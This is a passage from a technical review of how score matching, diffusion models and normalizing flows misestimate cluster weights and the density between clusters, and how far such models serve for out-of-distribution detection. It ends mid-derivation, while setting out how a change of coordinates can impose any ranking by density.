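Many models can compute a density only up to an unknown constant, because adding up the density over all inputs takes too long. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids the constant by fitting the slope of the log-density instead. The slope at x, ∇log q(x), is called the score, and training minimises the Fisher divergence:

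F(p, q) = average of |∇log q(x) − ∇log p(x)|², over x from the data

Hyvärinen showed how to rewrite this so that it needs only examples and not the true slope. But the slope loses other constants too. Wenliang and colleagues consider data from two clusters with no overlap, with densities p₁ and p₂ and shares π and 1 − π. In the region of the first cluster,

log p(x) = ln π + log p₁(x), so ∇log p(x) = ∇log p₁(x)

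In the second region, ln(1 − π) disappears in the same way. The Fisher divergence is zero for any model with the right shape in each cluster, whatever weights it gives the clusters. Score matching therefore controls the shape error KL(pₖ‖qₖ) but not the weight error ln(vₖ/wₖ).

If some density connects the clusters, the slope along the way determines their relative weight, and score matching finds the right answer given unlimited data. In practice there may be almost no examples along the way. Return to the two clusters at −5 and 5, and let θ be the weight of the right-hand one. The score is

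−x + 5 tanh(5x + ½ ln(θ/(1 − θ)))

When θ changes from 0.5 to 0.9, the point where the score switches from one cluster's to the other's moves by 0.22. The score hardly changes at points more than 1 away from the midpoint, and when the weights are equal, only about three examples in 100,000 fall within 1 of the midpoint.

The weights the model gives the clusters then depend on details of the training. In a simplified case with very smooth kernels, Wenliang and colleagues found that the ratio of the two clusters' densities, which should be π/(1 − π), is about exp(c(π − ½)), where c depends on the dimension, the kernel width and the penalty. If π is 0.75, the ratio should be 3, but it is 1.03 when c is 0.1 and 7 × 10¹⁰ when c is 100. They say it is unclear how far this result applies to other settings, but their comparison with models trained by maximum likelihood is broadly consistent with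 it. The maximum-likelihood models usually reached higher log-densities, while the score-matching model generally followed the shape of the data better. As a simple workaround, they suggest finding the clusters first, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by the number of examples.

*Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026) measures how fast the information about the weights disappears, using two round normal clusters with known centres, so that only the weight is unknown. It uses the isoperimetric constant, which is small when a cut through a region of very low density can split the distribution into two large parts. The constant is 0.80 for a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the paper's formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for equal clusters at −5 and 5. Koehler and colleagues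 had earlier proved, for a broad class of models, that in the worst direction the variance of the score-matching estimate exceeds that of maximum likelihood by a factor at least proportional to one over the constant.

### Does diffusion noise restore the weights?

Diffusion models also learn scores, but at many levels of added noise. When the noise is strong enough for the clusters to overlap, the score in well-populated regions does depend on the clusters' weights. Three papers from 2026 conclude that this can solve the problem, but a fourth reports that the problem remains in the log-densities some diffusion models learn.

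The positive case is clearest in an identity that Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, use to analyse data from two regression lines with unknown weights. Adding the same noise to two densities lowers the KL divergence between them, and the rate of the fall is proportional to the Fisher divergence at that noise level. Adding up the Fisher divergences along the whole path, with suitable weights, therefore gives

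KL without noise − KL at the final noise level

If the final noise is strong enough to make the two densities nearly identical, the second term vanishes and score matching becomes maximum likelihood. If the true weights are equal but a model's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. Almost all of this comes from noise levels at which the clusters overlap, because the Fisher divergence is practically zero at low noise. Luo and Hashemi also prove that, at any single noise level, the training signal for the weights tends to zero as the clusters move apart.

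Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues reach a matching result for limited data. Their error bound for ordinary score matching gets worse as the clusters move apart, but their bound for the diffusion version need not if the noising runs for long enough. In their set-up, noising for time t multiplies the distance between the centres by e⁻ᵗ and keeps each cluster's width the same. Centres that start at −5 and 5 come within about one standard deviation of the midpoint at t = 1.6, and centres that start at −50 and 50 do so at t = 3.9, so the required time grows slowly with the separation.

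These two analyses assume that the model knows the form of the clusters. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar et al., 2026) examines the samples a diffusion model generates. It defines a sensitivity index L and shows that the squared error in a cluster's weight is at most the excess loss (the diffusion training loss minus its minimum) divided by L. For two normal clusters with centres 9 apart, the paper gives L as at least 0.37 in one place and at least 0.27 in another. With an excess loss of 0.001, the error in the weight is then at most about 0.05 or 0.06, respectively. For two equal clusters, an error of that size changes the log-density difference by about 0.2 nats.

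They also trained diffusion models on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. With a standard noise schedule, the share of ones among the generated images was off by 1% of its true value. A schedule designed to reduce the index tenfold raised the error to 31%, about half a nat in the log-density difference, although the individual images looked about as good. In a similar test on Gaussian clusters, the weights drifted even when the generator used the exact score, because the altered schedule had made the result more sensitive to errors from taking only 100 steps.

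OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) reach a different conclusion about the log-density in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*. They train networks that output an energy, which is minus the log-density up to a constant, at each noise level. To correct the learned log-density, they propose adding a second task to score matching, in which the model classifies which noise level a sample came from. On a mixture of 40 normal clusters in 128 dimensions, score matching alone generated samples at least as good as those of the combined method, but its classification loss was 384, against 4.4 for the combined method.

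Part of that difference may come from the unknown constant that score matching leaves in the energy at every noise level. The classification task compares noise levels, so wrong constants raise the loss even if the cluster weights are right. In a more direct test, which combined the densities of separately trained models, the combined method better preserved the proportion of samples in each region.

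Both sides can be right. In the analyses by Luo and Hashemi and by Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues, one set of weights determines the score at every noise level, so learning the weights at high noise also fixes them at zero noise. A network that takes the noise level as an input has no such constraint, so its energy at zero noise can have the wrong weights while its scores at higher noise are correct. Its samples can still come out in the right proportions, because they pass through all the noise levels during generation and divide between the clusters while the clusters still overlap.

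The method for computing log-density from a diffusion model should therefore affect OOD detection. One method follows the deterministic path from an input to pure noise. It uses every noise level and gives the density of the samples generated by running the same path in reverse. Another method takes an energy from the network using only the zero-noise level, which has no information about the cluster weights. None of these papers compares the two methods on clustered data.

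A training method that gives the correct cluster weights in principle can still produce an inaccurate fit. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) trained small networks on two equal clusters at −10 and 10. Over 100 trials, an objective based on likelihood consistently did better than score matching, and its advantage grew with the number of steps it used along the noise path.

### Data on a thin surface

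Everything so far assumes that the data have a true density, but images may not have one if they lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Such a surface has no volume, so a model can raise the density on it without limit by concentrating its probability ever closer to the surface. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, call the resulting failure manifold overfitting, in which the model finds the surface but learns the wrong distribution along it.

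In the simplest example from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 30% of the data is at −1 and 70% is at 1. The model places a narrow normal bump at each point, but gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The wrong weights lower the average log-density by a fixed 0.58 nats. Each halving of the bumps' width raises it by 0.69 nats, so one halving more than makes up for the wrong weights, and the average log-density can still grow without limit. They also prove that for any smooth distribution along a sufficiently regular surface, whether or not it matches the data, there is a sequence of densities that approaches it while growing to infinity at every point of the surface.

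The theorem shows that a high likelihood is not evidence of correct weights, but it doesn't show that training will produce wrong ones. At any fixed width, the correct weights in the example give the highest likelihood, so the outcome depends on whether training corrects the weights before the narrowing dominates training. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the two points, it gave the right-hand point a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.70, an error of about 0.7 nats in the log-density difference.

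Clusters can also differ in how fast their densities grow. According to the survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the average log-density can go to infinity even if the density does so on only part of the surface, as long as it doesn't fall to zero on the rest. One cluster's density could then rise without limit above another's, even when the weights are right. If a model spreads its probability a distance s around the surface, the log-density of a cluster with d dimensions out of D grows roughly as (D − d) ln(1/s). Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the log-density of an 8-dimensional cluster by about 9.2 nats relative to that of a 12-dimensional one. There is no true difference to compare this with, so the overconfidence gap is undefined unless one first fixes a noise level.

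Held-out data do not reveal manifold overfitting, because they lie on the same surface as the training data. When a model overfits small clusters, by contrast, the held-out log-density falls.

Adding a little noise to the data gives them a true density again, but a very sharp one that is still hard to learn. In *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022), adding noise reduced a standard measure of the distance between a normalizing flow's samples and real images from 137 to 103 for handwritten digits, but the measure stayed at 223 for CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that the noisy densities may still be too peaked, but it measured only sample quality, so this is a conjecture.

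### Which way each method pushes

The table shows the direction of each error for a tight cluster compared with a wide one, except where the cluster's size matters more.

| Training | Weights of the clusters | Shape within a cluster | Effect on the log-density difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with a model that is too smooth | Roughly right | Too wide, especially in tight clusters | Usually shrinks |
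| Maximum likelihood with many parameters per example | Roughly right | Follows accidents of the sample | Small clusters rise on training data and fall on new data |
| Score matching at one low noise level | Poorly determined | Roughly right | Can move either way |
| Score matching over all noise levels | Right if the levels are consistent with each other | Roughly right | Little change |
| Maximum likelihood on a thin surface | May be wrong | Too thin across the surface | Can grow without limit |

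A trained density is therefore not necessarily smoother than the data. A normalizing flow trained on images could be both too smooth along the surface and too sharp across it.

Errors in a cluster's shape also grow with the number of dimensions, while errors in its weight do not. Making a cluster 10% too wide in every direction lowers its average log-density by 0.9 nats in 100 dimensions and by 26 nats in 3,072. In image models, a small error of this kind can change the log-density more than any plausible error in the weights.

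## What density do models give the empty space between clusters?

A trained model gives some density to the space between clusters, where the true density is almost zero. If it gives too much, a detector that uses the model will accept inputs there that are unlike any of the data.

A model that is too simple can give the space between clusters more density than the clusters themselves. Suppose we fit one normal distribution to two equal clusters on a line, centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum-likelihood fit has the mean and variance of the whole dataset, which are 0 and 17. Its density at the midpoint is 0.097, about 720 times the true value of 0.00013 and higher than its own density at the cluster centres, 0.060. Likelihood scoring with this model therefore gives an input at 0 a higher score than every member of either cluster. A threshold that rejects 5%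 of the data accepts everything from about −5.6 to 5.6. With the true density, the same rule would accept only points within 1.96 of a centre.

A mixture of two normal distributions would fit this example well, but real clusters are rarely normally distributed. Normalizing flows can fit much more complicated shapes, but they also tend to assign density to the gaps between clusters.

### Why flows leave filaments

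A flow's map from noise to data is continuous, and so is its inverse. The noise usually comes from a single normal distribution, called the base distribution. The map can bend, stretch and squeeze the base distribution but cannot split it into separate pieces. To cover two clusters, it has to stretch part of the base distribution across the gap between them, which leaves a thin strip of density there, called a filament.

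In one dimension, only one increasing map turns a standard normal distribution into the two-cluster mixture. By the change-of-variables formula, its slope at each point is the base density there divided by the mixture's density at the point it maps to. For clusters at −4 and 4, the slope at the midpoint is 0.399/0.000134, or e⁸, about 2,981. For clusters at −a and a, it is e^(a²/2), so clusters at −10 and 10 require a slope of about 5 × 10²¹. If a symmetric flow's slope never exceeds 100, its density at the midpoint is at least 0.004, which is about 30 times the true density for the clusters at −4 and 4.

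In two or more dimensions, a filament can be much denser than stretching alone would make it, because the map may also squeeze the strip sideways. If the map stretches a strip a thousandfold along the gap and squeezes it a hundredfold sideways, the density falls only tenfold.

*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this argument. It measures steepness by the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest M for which the map never lengthens or shortens a distance by more than a factor of M. If the supports of the base and data distributions (roughly, the regions where they place probability) differ in their number of pieces or holes, M must grow without bound as the flow approaches the data distribution.

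Two normal clusters don't strictly meet this condition because their density, like the base's, is positive everywhere, as Baruah (2025) points out in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*. An exact map exists, with M = 2,981 in the example. But Cornish and colleagues also prove that M must be large whenever the data are close to a distribution in separate pieces and the flow fits them well.

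How much this matters depends on the type of flow. Residual flows limit the steepness of each layer with a constant κ below 1, so the steepness of L layers together is at most max(1 + κ, 1/(1 − κ))^L. With κ = 0.5, this limit is 2^L, and an exact fit would need at least 12 layers for the clusters at −4 and 4, and at least 73 for clusters at −10 and 10. In two-dimensional tests by Cornish and colleagues, a 10-layer residual flow visibly placed density outside the data, and a 100-layer flow did better.

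Most other flows have no such limit and can in principle come as close to the data as one likes. However, a computer may be unable to invert a very steep map accurately, which makes the computed densities unreliable. Cornish and colleagues avoid the steepness by replacing the single map with a continuous family of maps, but their model gives only a lower bound on the log-density instead of its exact value.

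This difficulty also affects models other than flows. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) study models that turn Gaussian noise into data with a deterministic network, including variational autoencoders. They prove a lower bound on the KL divergence between the data and the model that depends on how separated the clusters are and how steep the network is. Engineers often limit steepness to keep training stable, which worsens the fit. Diffusion models did not have this problem in their experiments.

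The deterministic path of a diffusion model is also a continuous, invertible map, and on a line, a perfect diffusion model has the same slope of 2,981 at the midpoint as any other perfect flow. But it builds up this slope over many steps, and a thousand steps that each stretch by 0.8% are enough. Continuous flows have the same advantage. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) uses one because ordinary flows trained by maximum likelihood tend to put noticeable probability on bridges between clusters.

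Filaments also show up in the samples a flow generates. Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Sampling with Langevin Dynamics in the Latent Space*, trained flows on mixtures of two to nine normal clusters and found stray samples between them. Ordinary sampling from a flow is exact, so these samples reflect probability that the model places in the gap. To reduce them, the paper proposes a sampler that tends to reject points where the map stretches space strongly. It lowered the estimated KL divergence between the samples and the data from 0.263 to 0.057 nats for two clusters and from 1.764 to 0.151 for nine. The sampler doesn't change the flow's density, so it doesn't improve out-of-distribution detection.

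### Base distributions with several pieces

If the base distribution has as many separate pieces as the data, the map doesn't have to split any of them. Baruah found that a single normal base left bridges of density between well-separated clusters in two and three dimensions, and that a mixture with the right number of components fitted much better. This approach requires knowing the number of clusters in advance.

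Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows*, let the model learn the shape of the base instead. The procedure draws a point from a normal distribution and accepts it with a probability computed by a neural network; otherwise it draws again. If the network rejects nearly every point in a strip through the middle, the base splits in two. To save time, the procedure always accepts the hundredth draw, which leaves a faint background of density in the strip. This background has a negligible weight if the network accepts half of all draws, but a weight of about 0.6% if it accepts one in twenty.

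The experiment tested three base distributions on two-dimensional data with a RealNVP flow. Each RealNVP layer leaves part of the input unchanged and uses that part to compute how to scale and shift the rest. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for the 16-layer flows.

| Data | Normal base | Mixture of 10 normals | Resampled base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Eight clusters in a circle | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
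| Two rings | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.4 |

With the normal base distribution, the model joined the clusters with filaments of density and left gaps in the rings. The mixture base fitted the separate clusters much better but still did not fit the rings. The resampled base removed the visible defects from all three targets. The ranking of the bases was the same with residual flows.

The improvements in divergence are small compared with the visible change, partly because maximum likelihood hardly penalises a small amount of density where there are no data. The values of 10.4 and 1.77 are suspiciously high for fits without visible defects, and probably include a constant unrelated to the fit. A later test of the same method on rings and moons gave values below 0.1, but it averaged over samples from the model instead of the data.

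On four tables of real measurements, the resampled base raised the average log-density of held-out data by 0 to 1.2 nats compared with an ordinary flow. It is unclear whether removing filaments contributed to this gain, because these datasets may not have separate clusters.

### One flow per cluster

That later test comes from *Piecewise Normalizing Flows* (Bevins, Handley and Gessey-Jones, 2024), which divides the data instead of the base distribution. It finds the clusters first and fits a separate model, in this case a flow, to each, as in the workaround that Wenliang and colleagues suggested for score matching. *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) also combines several flows when it has to predict a region in separate parts, because a single flow could cover them only with extreme distortion.

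Bevins and colleagues compared three methods of similar size, training each ten times: a single autoregressive flow with a normal base, piecewise autoregressive flows with normal bases, and a RealNVP with a resampled base. The table gives the estimated KL divergence from model to data, in nats.

| Data | Single flow | Resampled base | Piecewise flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | −0.054 ± 0.009 | 0.028 ± 0.055 | 0.004 ± 0.022 |
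| Eight clusters in a circle | −0.046 ± 0.050 | 0.231 ± 0.138 | 0.001 ± 0.005 |
| Two rings | 0.015 ± 0.078 | 0.080 ± 0.106 | 0.031 ± 0.032 |

The piecewise flows have lower average divergences than the resampled base on all three, though the error ranges overlap on two. They don't clearly beat the single flow, which shows bridges in plots but has a divergence near zero. A bridge with 1% of the model's probability, in a place where the model's log density is 10 nats too high, would add about 0.09 nats to the divergence. Either the bridges contain less probability than that or the estimates are too noisy to detect them. The second possibility is a real concern because a KL divergence can't be negative, and the estimate of −0.054 is six times its stated error below zero.

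The method also depends on finding the right clusters. On the two rings, three clustering algorithms gave divergences of 0.04 or less, while three others gave between 0.42 and 0.85. On each of four real datasets without obvious clusters, the single flow had the higher average log-density, by 0.04 to 0.78 nats. Splitting data that form one group gives each flow fewer examples with no benefit.

### Adding noise and then removing it

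Some of the error in the gaps may come from poor training and not from the topological limit. Tran, Michiardi and colleagues (2023), in *One-Line-of-Code Data Mollification Improves Optimization of Likelihood-based Generative Models*, keep the flow and its normal base unchanged, but add noise to the data early in training. At each step the flow sees

√(1 − s²) × data point + s × standard normal noise

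where s² starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0. At first the target is pure noise, which is easy to fit. As the noise fades, the clusters separate gradually, and each fit is a good starting point for the next.

One experiment used a five-layer RealNVP trained on 10,000 points from two round clusters in the plane, with centres 4 apart and standard deviations of 2/3. Ordinary training fitted the low-density region badly and got the slopes of the log-density there wrong. Mollification reduced the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the model's samples and held-out data, from 15.5 to 2.5 in the paper's scaling. The plots also showed a much better density between the clusters.

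These clusters are fairly close together. Along the line between them, the exact map has a slope of only about 60 at the midpoint. The same type of flow with the same base fitted the data much better after a different training schedule, so the topological limit can't explain most of the original error. But the measured improvement covers the whole distribution, so we can't tell how much of it came from the gap.

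Mollification also improved the average held-out log-density on four real tables for each of three flow types. For the RealNVP on a dataset of red wines, it rose from −27.8 to −12.5. The paper reports that a small constant amount of noise gave no particular benefit, so the gradual removal seems to be essential. It did not test OOD detection. (The final model is trained on clean data, which makes this a different idea from keeping a density smooth on purpose to help detection.)

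### Filaments and detection in robot perception

Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, tested whether a better-shaped base helps to recognise unfamiliar objects. They started with an object detector, a network that finds and classifies objects in a picture. They trained flows on the class scores it computes for each object, and flagged objects with low log-density as unfamiliar. Their own method learns a resampled base for each class, using an information-bottleneck objective that balances fitting the overall density against keeping the classes distinguishable in the base.

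They compared seven combinations on two collections of photographs, Pascal VOC and MS COCO, adapted to include objects from unknown classes. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| Base distribution | Bottleneck objective | Pascal VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single normal | no | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| Mixture of normals | no | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Resampled | no | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| One normal per class | no | 0.923 | 0.930 |
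| One resampled base per class | no | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| One normal per class | yes | 0.934 | 0.924 |
| One resampled base per class | yes | 0.946 | 0.934 |

Replacing the single normal base with a resampled one raised the AUROC by 0.009 on Pascal VOC and by 0.001 on MS COCO, where results varied by as much between runs. The full method raised it by 0.031 and 0.010, respectively. Most of that gain depended on the bottleneck objective, because without it, one resampled base per class did about as well as a single normal base. But once the objective was in place, changing the shape of the base added 0.012 on Pascal VOC and 0.010 on MS COCO.

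The better base improved detection modestly, but the experiment doesn't show that removing filaments was the reason. The bottleneck objective changes how the classes are arranged everywhere, not only in the gaps. Feng and colleagues show filaments disappearing in two-dimensional examples, but they don't report whether the unknown objects that the simpler flows missed lay in filaments.

They also trained an object detector on synthetic images of a valve and a crawler robot, and ran it on a flying inspection robot, where every real object counted as OOD. Their method again did better than the alternatives, especially at low false-positive rates. But the synthetic images were highly realistic, so many of these OOD inputs may have been close to a training cluster rather than between two.

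### How often do real inputs fall in the gap?

None of these papers measured which out-of-distribution points the models failed to detect. The "out-of-distribution samples" of Coeurdoux and colleagues are points that the flow itself generated, and the work on resampled bases, piecewise flows and mollification measured how well the models fit the data.

Even in the gap, too high a density doesn't always make the detector miss an input. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold that rejects 5% of the data lies at a log-density of about −3.5. The flow with a slope of 100 gives the midpoint a log-density of −5.5, so the detector still flags it, although the density is 30 times too high.

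More dimensions make this worse. Suppose each input has 99 more numbers that follow the same standard normal distribution in both clusters, and the OOD inputs differ from the data only in that their first number is exactly 0. The table shows the share of OOD inputs that a 5% threshold flags.

| Model | 1 dimension, centres at ±4 | 100 dimensions, centres at ±4 | 100 dimensions, centres at ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
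| Correct density | all | 22% | practically all |
| Flow with a slope of 100 at the midpoint | all | 11% | 11% |
| Single normal distribution | none | 4% | 4% |

The 99 shared numbers make the log-density vary by about 7 nats between inputs. For clusters at ±4, this variation hides much of the true dip in the gap, and even a perfect model misses most of the OOD inputs. At ±10, a perfect model detects nearly all of them, but the flow still misses 89%. The flow would need a slope of about 850,000 at the midpoint to detect half. Filaments therefore do the most harm when the clusters are far apart and the inputs have many dimensions, if OOD inputs occur between the clusters.

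Real OOD inputs seem unlikely to fall between clusters of raw images. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which cameras rarely produce, and a thin filament takes up so little space that an unrelated image would hardly ever land in it. Such inputs are more plausible for class scores or other learned features, where an unfamiliar animal that looks partly like a dog and partly like a horse could lie between the two clusters. A machine moving from one normal operating state to another could also pass through the gap. One could test this by fitting a single flow and piecewise flows to the same features, then counting the real OOD inputs between clusters that only the single flow classifies as in-distribution.

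## How can the uniformity of a density model be measured?

The literature on density models has no agreed measure of uniformity. (For learned features, the word usually describes how evenly feature vectors cover a sphere, which is a different quantity.) Three quantities could serve as a measure: the model's divergence from a uniform density, the variance of its log-density over data, and its smoothness relative to the data. Which of two models is flatter can depend on the quantity used. Flatness can also vary within one model, since a flow that leaves filaments between clusters is flatter than the data there but can be sharper than the data elsewhere.

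### Divergence from a uniform density

Suppose a bounded region of volume V contains practically all of the model's probability. The uniform density u on that region is 1/V everywhere, and the KL divergence from the model q to u is

KL(q‖u) = average of log q(x) over x from the model − log(1/V) = ln V − H(q)

This is zero only if the model is uniform on the region. Averaging the negative log-density of samples drawn from the model gives an estimate of H(q). This requires no real data, but it does require a normalised density, so it doesn't work for a model that gives its density only up to an unknown constant.

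The divergence depends on the region chosen. Doubling the width of a 100-dimensional box adds 69 nats to every model's divergence. If two models use the same region, ln V cancels, and the difference between their divergences depends only on their entropies.

Digital images have a natural region, because each pixel value is one of 256 levels. Uniform noise over these levels has an entropy of 8 bits per value. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, report that PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, averages 3.57 bits per value on ImageNet64, a set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Apart from sampling error, this average can't be lower than the entropy of the data, so the photographs have an entropy at least 4.43 bits per value below that of uniform noise, or about 37,700 nats per image. Guth and colleagues warn that image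 processing, the conversion from continuous to discrete probabilities and the type of estimate can shift these figures by 0.5 bits per value or more. A shift of 0.5 bits is about 4,300 nats per image, so entropies from different papers are hard to compare.

Entropy also doesn't show whether clusters differ in density. The mixture from the two-cluster example, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 in 100 dimensions, has an entropy of 107.9 nats. If both clusters had a standard deviation of 0.707, the entropy would be the same, but the clusters would have the same typical log-density and a single threshold would reject the same fraction of each.

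Entropy also doesn't depend much on the gap between clusters. In one dimension, moving 1% of a model's probability from the clusters to an equally wide gap changes its entropy by only about 0.06 nats.

### Variance of log-density

Another measure is the variance of the model's log-density over held-out data. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) calls this quantity "varentropy" when the data come from the density itself. Write mₖ and vₖ for the mean and variance of log q on cluster k, and m for the overall mean. Then

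variance of log q = sum of wₖvₖ + sum of wₖ(mₖ − m)²

The first sum is the variance within clusters and the second is the variance between them. In the two-cluster example, a correct density has a variance of 50 squared nats within each cluster. The cluster means are 69.3 nats apart, so each is 34.7 nats from the overall mean. The variance between clusters is therefore about 1,200 squared nats, which is 96% of the total.

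The variance of the log-density within clusters grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the variance between clusters grows with the square of that number. With the same widths, the variance between clusters is 19% of the total in one dimension, 71% in ten and 99.9% in 3,072. *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions* (2010) proves that the variance grows at most in proportion to dimension for every log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards. Normal distributions are log-concave, so a single normal cluster never shows quadratic growth. The result doesn't cover a mixture of well-separated clusters, which is not log-concave.

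The variance between clusters can fall even when a single threshold treats the clusters less equally. If the tight cluster has ten times as many members as the wide one, the variance falls from about 1,200 to 424, because most inputs now belong to the same cluster. But the difference between the cluster means rises slightly, to 71.6 nats, and a single threshold rejects far more of the wide cluster than before. The difference between the means is therefore worth reporting alongside the variance.

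Total variance is easy to compute on real data, and it doesn't require a normalised density, because adding a constant to every log-density leaves it unchanged. Splitting it requires cluster labels, and real data may not have clear clusters. Guth and colleagues found that the log-densities of ImageNet64 photographs cover a broad range, with densely textured images at the low end and sparse ones at the high end. They attribute this range to a very tight inverse relation between density and volume, in which the less dense kinds of image occupy so much more volume that they still make up a substantial share of the data. The wide cluster in the two-cluster example holds half the data for the same reason, but the photographs could vary continuously from sparse to textured without forming clusters.

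The variance reflects only places where data occur, so it gives almost no information about the gap. It also can't show whether a model is flatter than the true density, which might have a low variance too.

### Smoothness relative to the data

The model's entropy minus the data's, H(q) − H(p), is positive when the model is more spread out than the data overall. For real data, however, H(p) is unknown, and the entropy identity gives only the sum H(p) + KL(p‖q). This sum can be the same for a poor model of concentrated data and a good model of varied data.

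Real data do allow a one-sided test. Rearranging the identity gives

H(q) − H(p) = KL(p‖q) + (average of log q over data − average of log q over the model's samples)

The divergence is never negative, so if real data have a higher average log-density than the model's own samples, the model's entropy exceeds the data's by at least that difference. If they don't, the test is inconclusive.

Where the true density is available, the slope of log q against log p gives more detail:

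slope = covariance of log q and log p / variance of log p

A slope below 1 means that the model compresses differences in log-density, as a density smoother than the true one would. Measuring the slope requires data with a known density formula, such as synthetic data. For this reason, de Bruin (2024), in *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, trained flows on normal distributions. When the test data had the same centre as the training data and between 0.25 and 1.75 times their spread, the model's log-density followed the true one with a small, nearly constant offset and about the same variance, so the slope was roughly right. But when de Bruin shifted the test data by 0.25 in 20 dimensions, the model's log-densities were so far above the true values that the two distributions no longer overlapped, which means the model was too flat away from the training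 data.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found a more complicated pattern using artificial languages, where the true probability of every sequence is known. The trained language models gave genuine sequences too little probability, especially rare ones, which makes the models steeper than the true distribution on genuine data. They also gave rare ill-formed sequences too much probability, which makes the models flatter than the true distribution outside the genuine data. A single slope for all inputs would average these opposite errors.

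Without the true density, some researchers compare models with each other. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) compare only how models rank images by density, because different methods often put densities on incomparable scales. On CIFAR-10, the rankings from a diffusion model and an autoregressive model had a correlation of 0.89. But a ranking can't measure flatness, because halving every log-density leaves the ranking unchanged. Agreement between models doesn't establish accuracy either. When Lu and colleagues trained another autoregressive model, iGPT, on a single image, its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of the fully trained version. A model can't learn the density of the whole collection from one image, so the two versions must share a bias.

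### Three models of the same clusters

The table gives the measures for the two-cluster example. The blurred model is the true density after adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The single normal distribution is the maximum-likelihood fit to all the data. The uniform density covers a box in which each coordinate lies between −100 and 100. The cluster centres are at −25 and 25 on the first axis.

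| | Correct density | Blurred model | Single normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 421.9 | 399.0 | 408.0 |
| Variance within clusters | 50 | 22 | 67 |
| Variance between clusters | 1,201 | 924 | 882 |
| Model entropy minus data entropy (nats) | 0 | 22.9 | 13.9 |
| Slope against the true log-density | 1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Log-density midway between the centres | −405 | −354 | −72 |

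The blurred model is flatter than the single normal by entropy, but the single normal has lower variance between clusters. Their slopes and total variances are almost equal. The single normal peaks in the gap, where it would accept any input, while the blurred model would still flag an input there, a difference that none of the other rows shows.

The overall slope also hides differences between the clusters. For the single normal, the slope is about 1.6 within the wide cluster, where the model's density is steeper than the data's, and 0.4 within the tight one, where it is flatter. The one-sided test works for the blurred model, where real data average 17.5 nats above the model's own samples, but not for the single normal, where the two averages are equal.

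### How a change of coordinates can make any density uniform

All of these measures depend on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much a change of coordinates can alter the ranking of inputs by density. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, the decision about whether an input is anomalous should not depend on how the input is represented. A perfect classifier meets this requirement, because if it recognises a cat from pixel values, an equivalent classifier can recognise the same cat from any reversible encoding of those values.

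Density scoring does not meet this requirement, because an invertible map f divides the density at x by |det J(x)|, the factor by which f scales volume near x.

In one dimension, f can be the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of a value below x. The slope of F at x is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. For example, the data might form two equally probable clusters, one at −5 with a standard deviation of 1 and a peak density of about 0.2, and the other at 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a peak density of about 0.4. F maps the wide cluster to the interval from 0 to 0.5 and the tight one to the interval from 0.5 to 1. The nearly empty stretch from −2 to 3.5 holds 0.135% of the probability, so F shrinks its length from 5.5 to 0.00135. An input at 0 now has the same density as every member of either cluster. The variance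 of log-density and the divergence from uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 are both zero, and no density threshold can separate one input from another.

In several dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh apply the cumulative distribution function one coordinate at a time, conditioning each coordinate on the ones before it. The determinant is then the product of the conditional densities, which is p(x) by the chain rule, so the new density is again 1. This works for any density that is positive throughout a convex region, including mixtures of normal clusters.

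A change of coordinates can also produce any desired ranking. Choose a continuous score s(x) that never falls below some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last with

integral from 0 to the last coordinate of p/s

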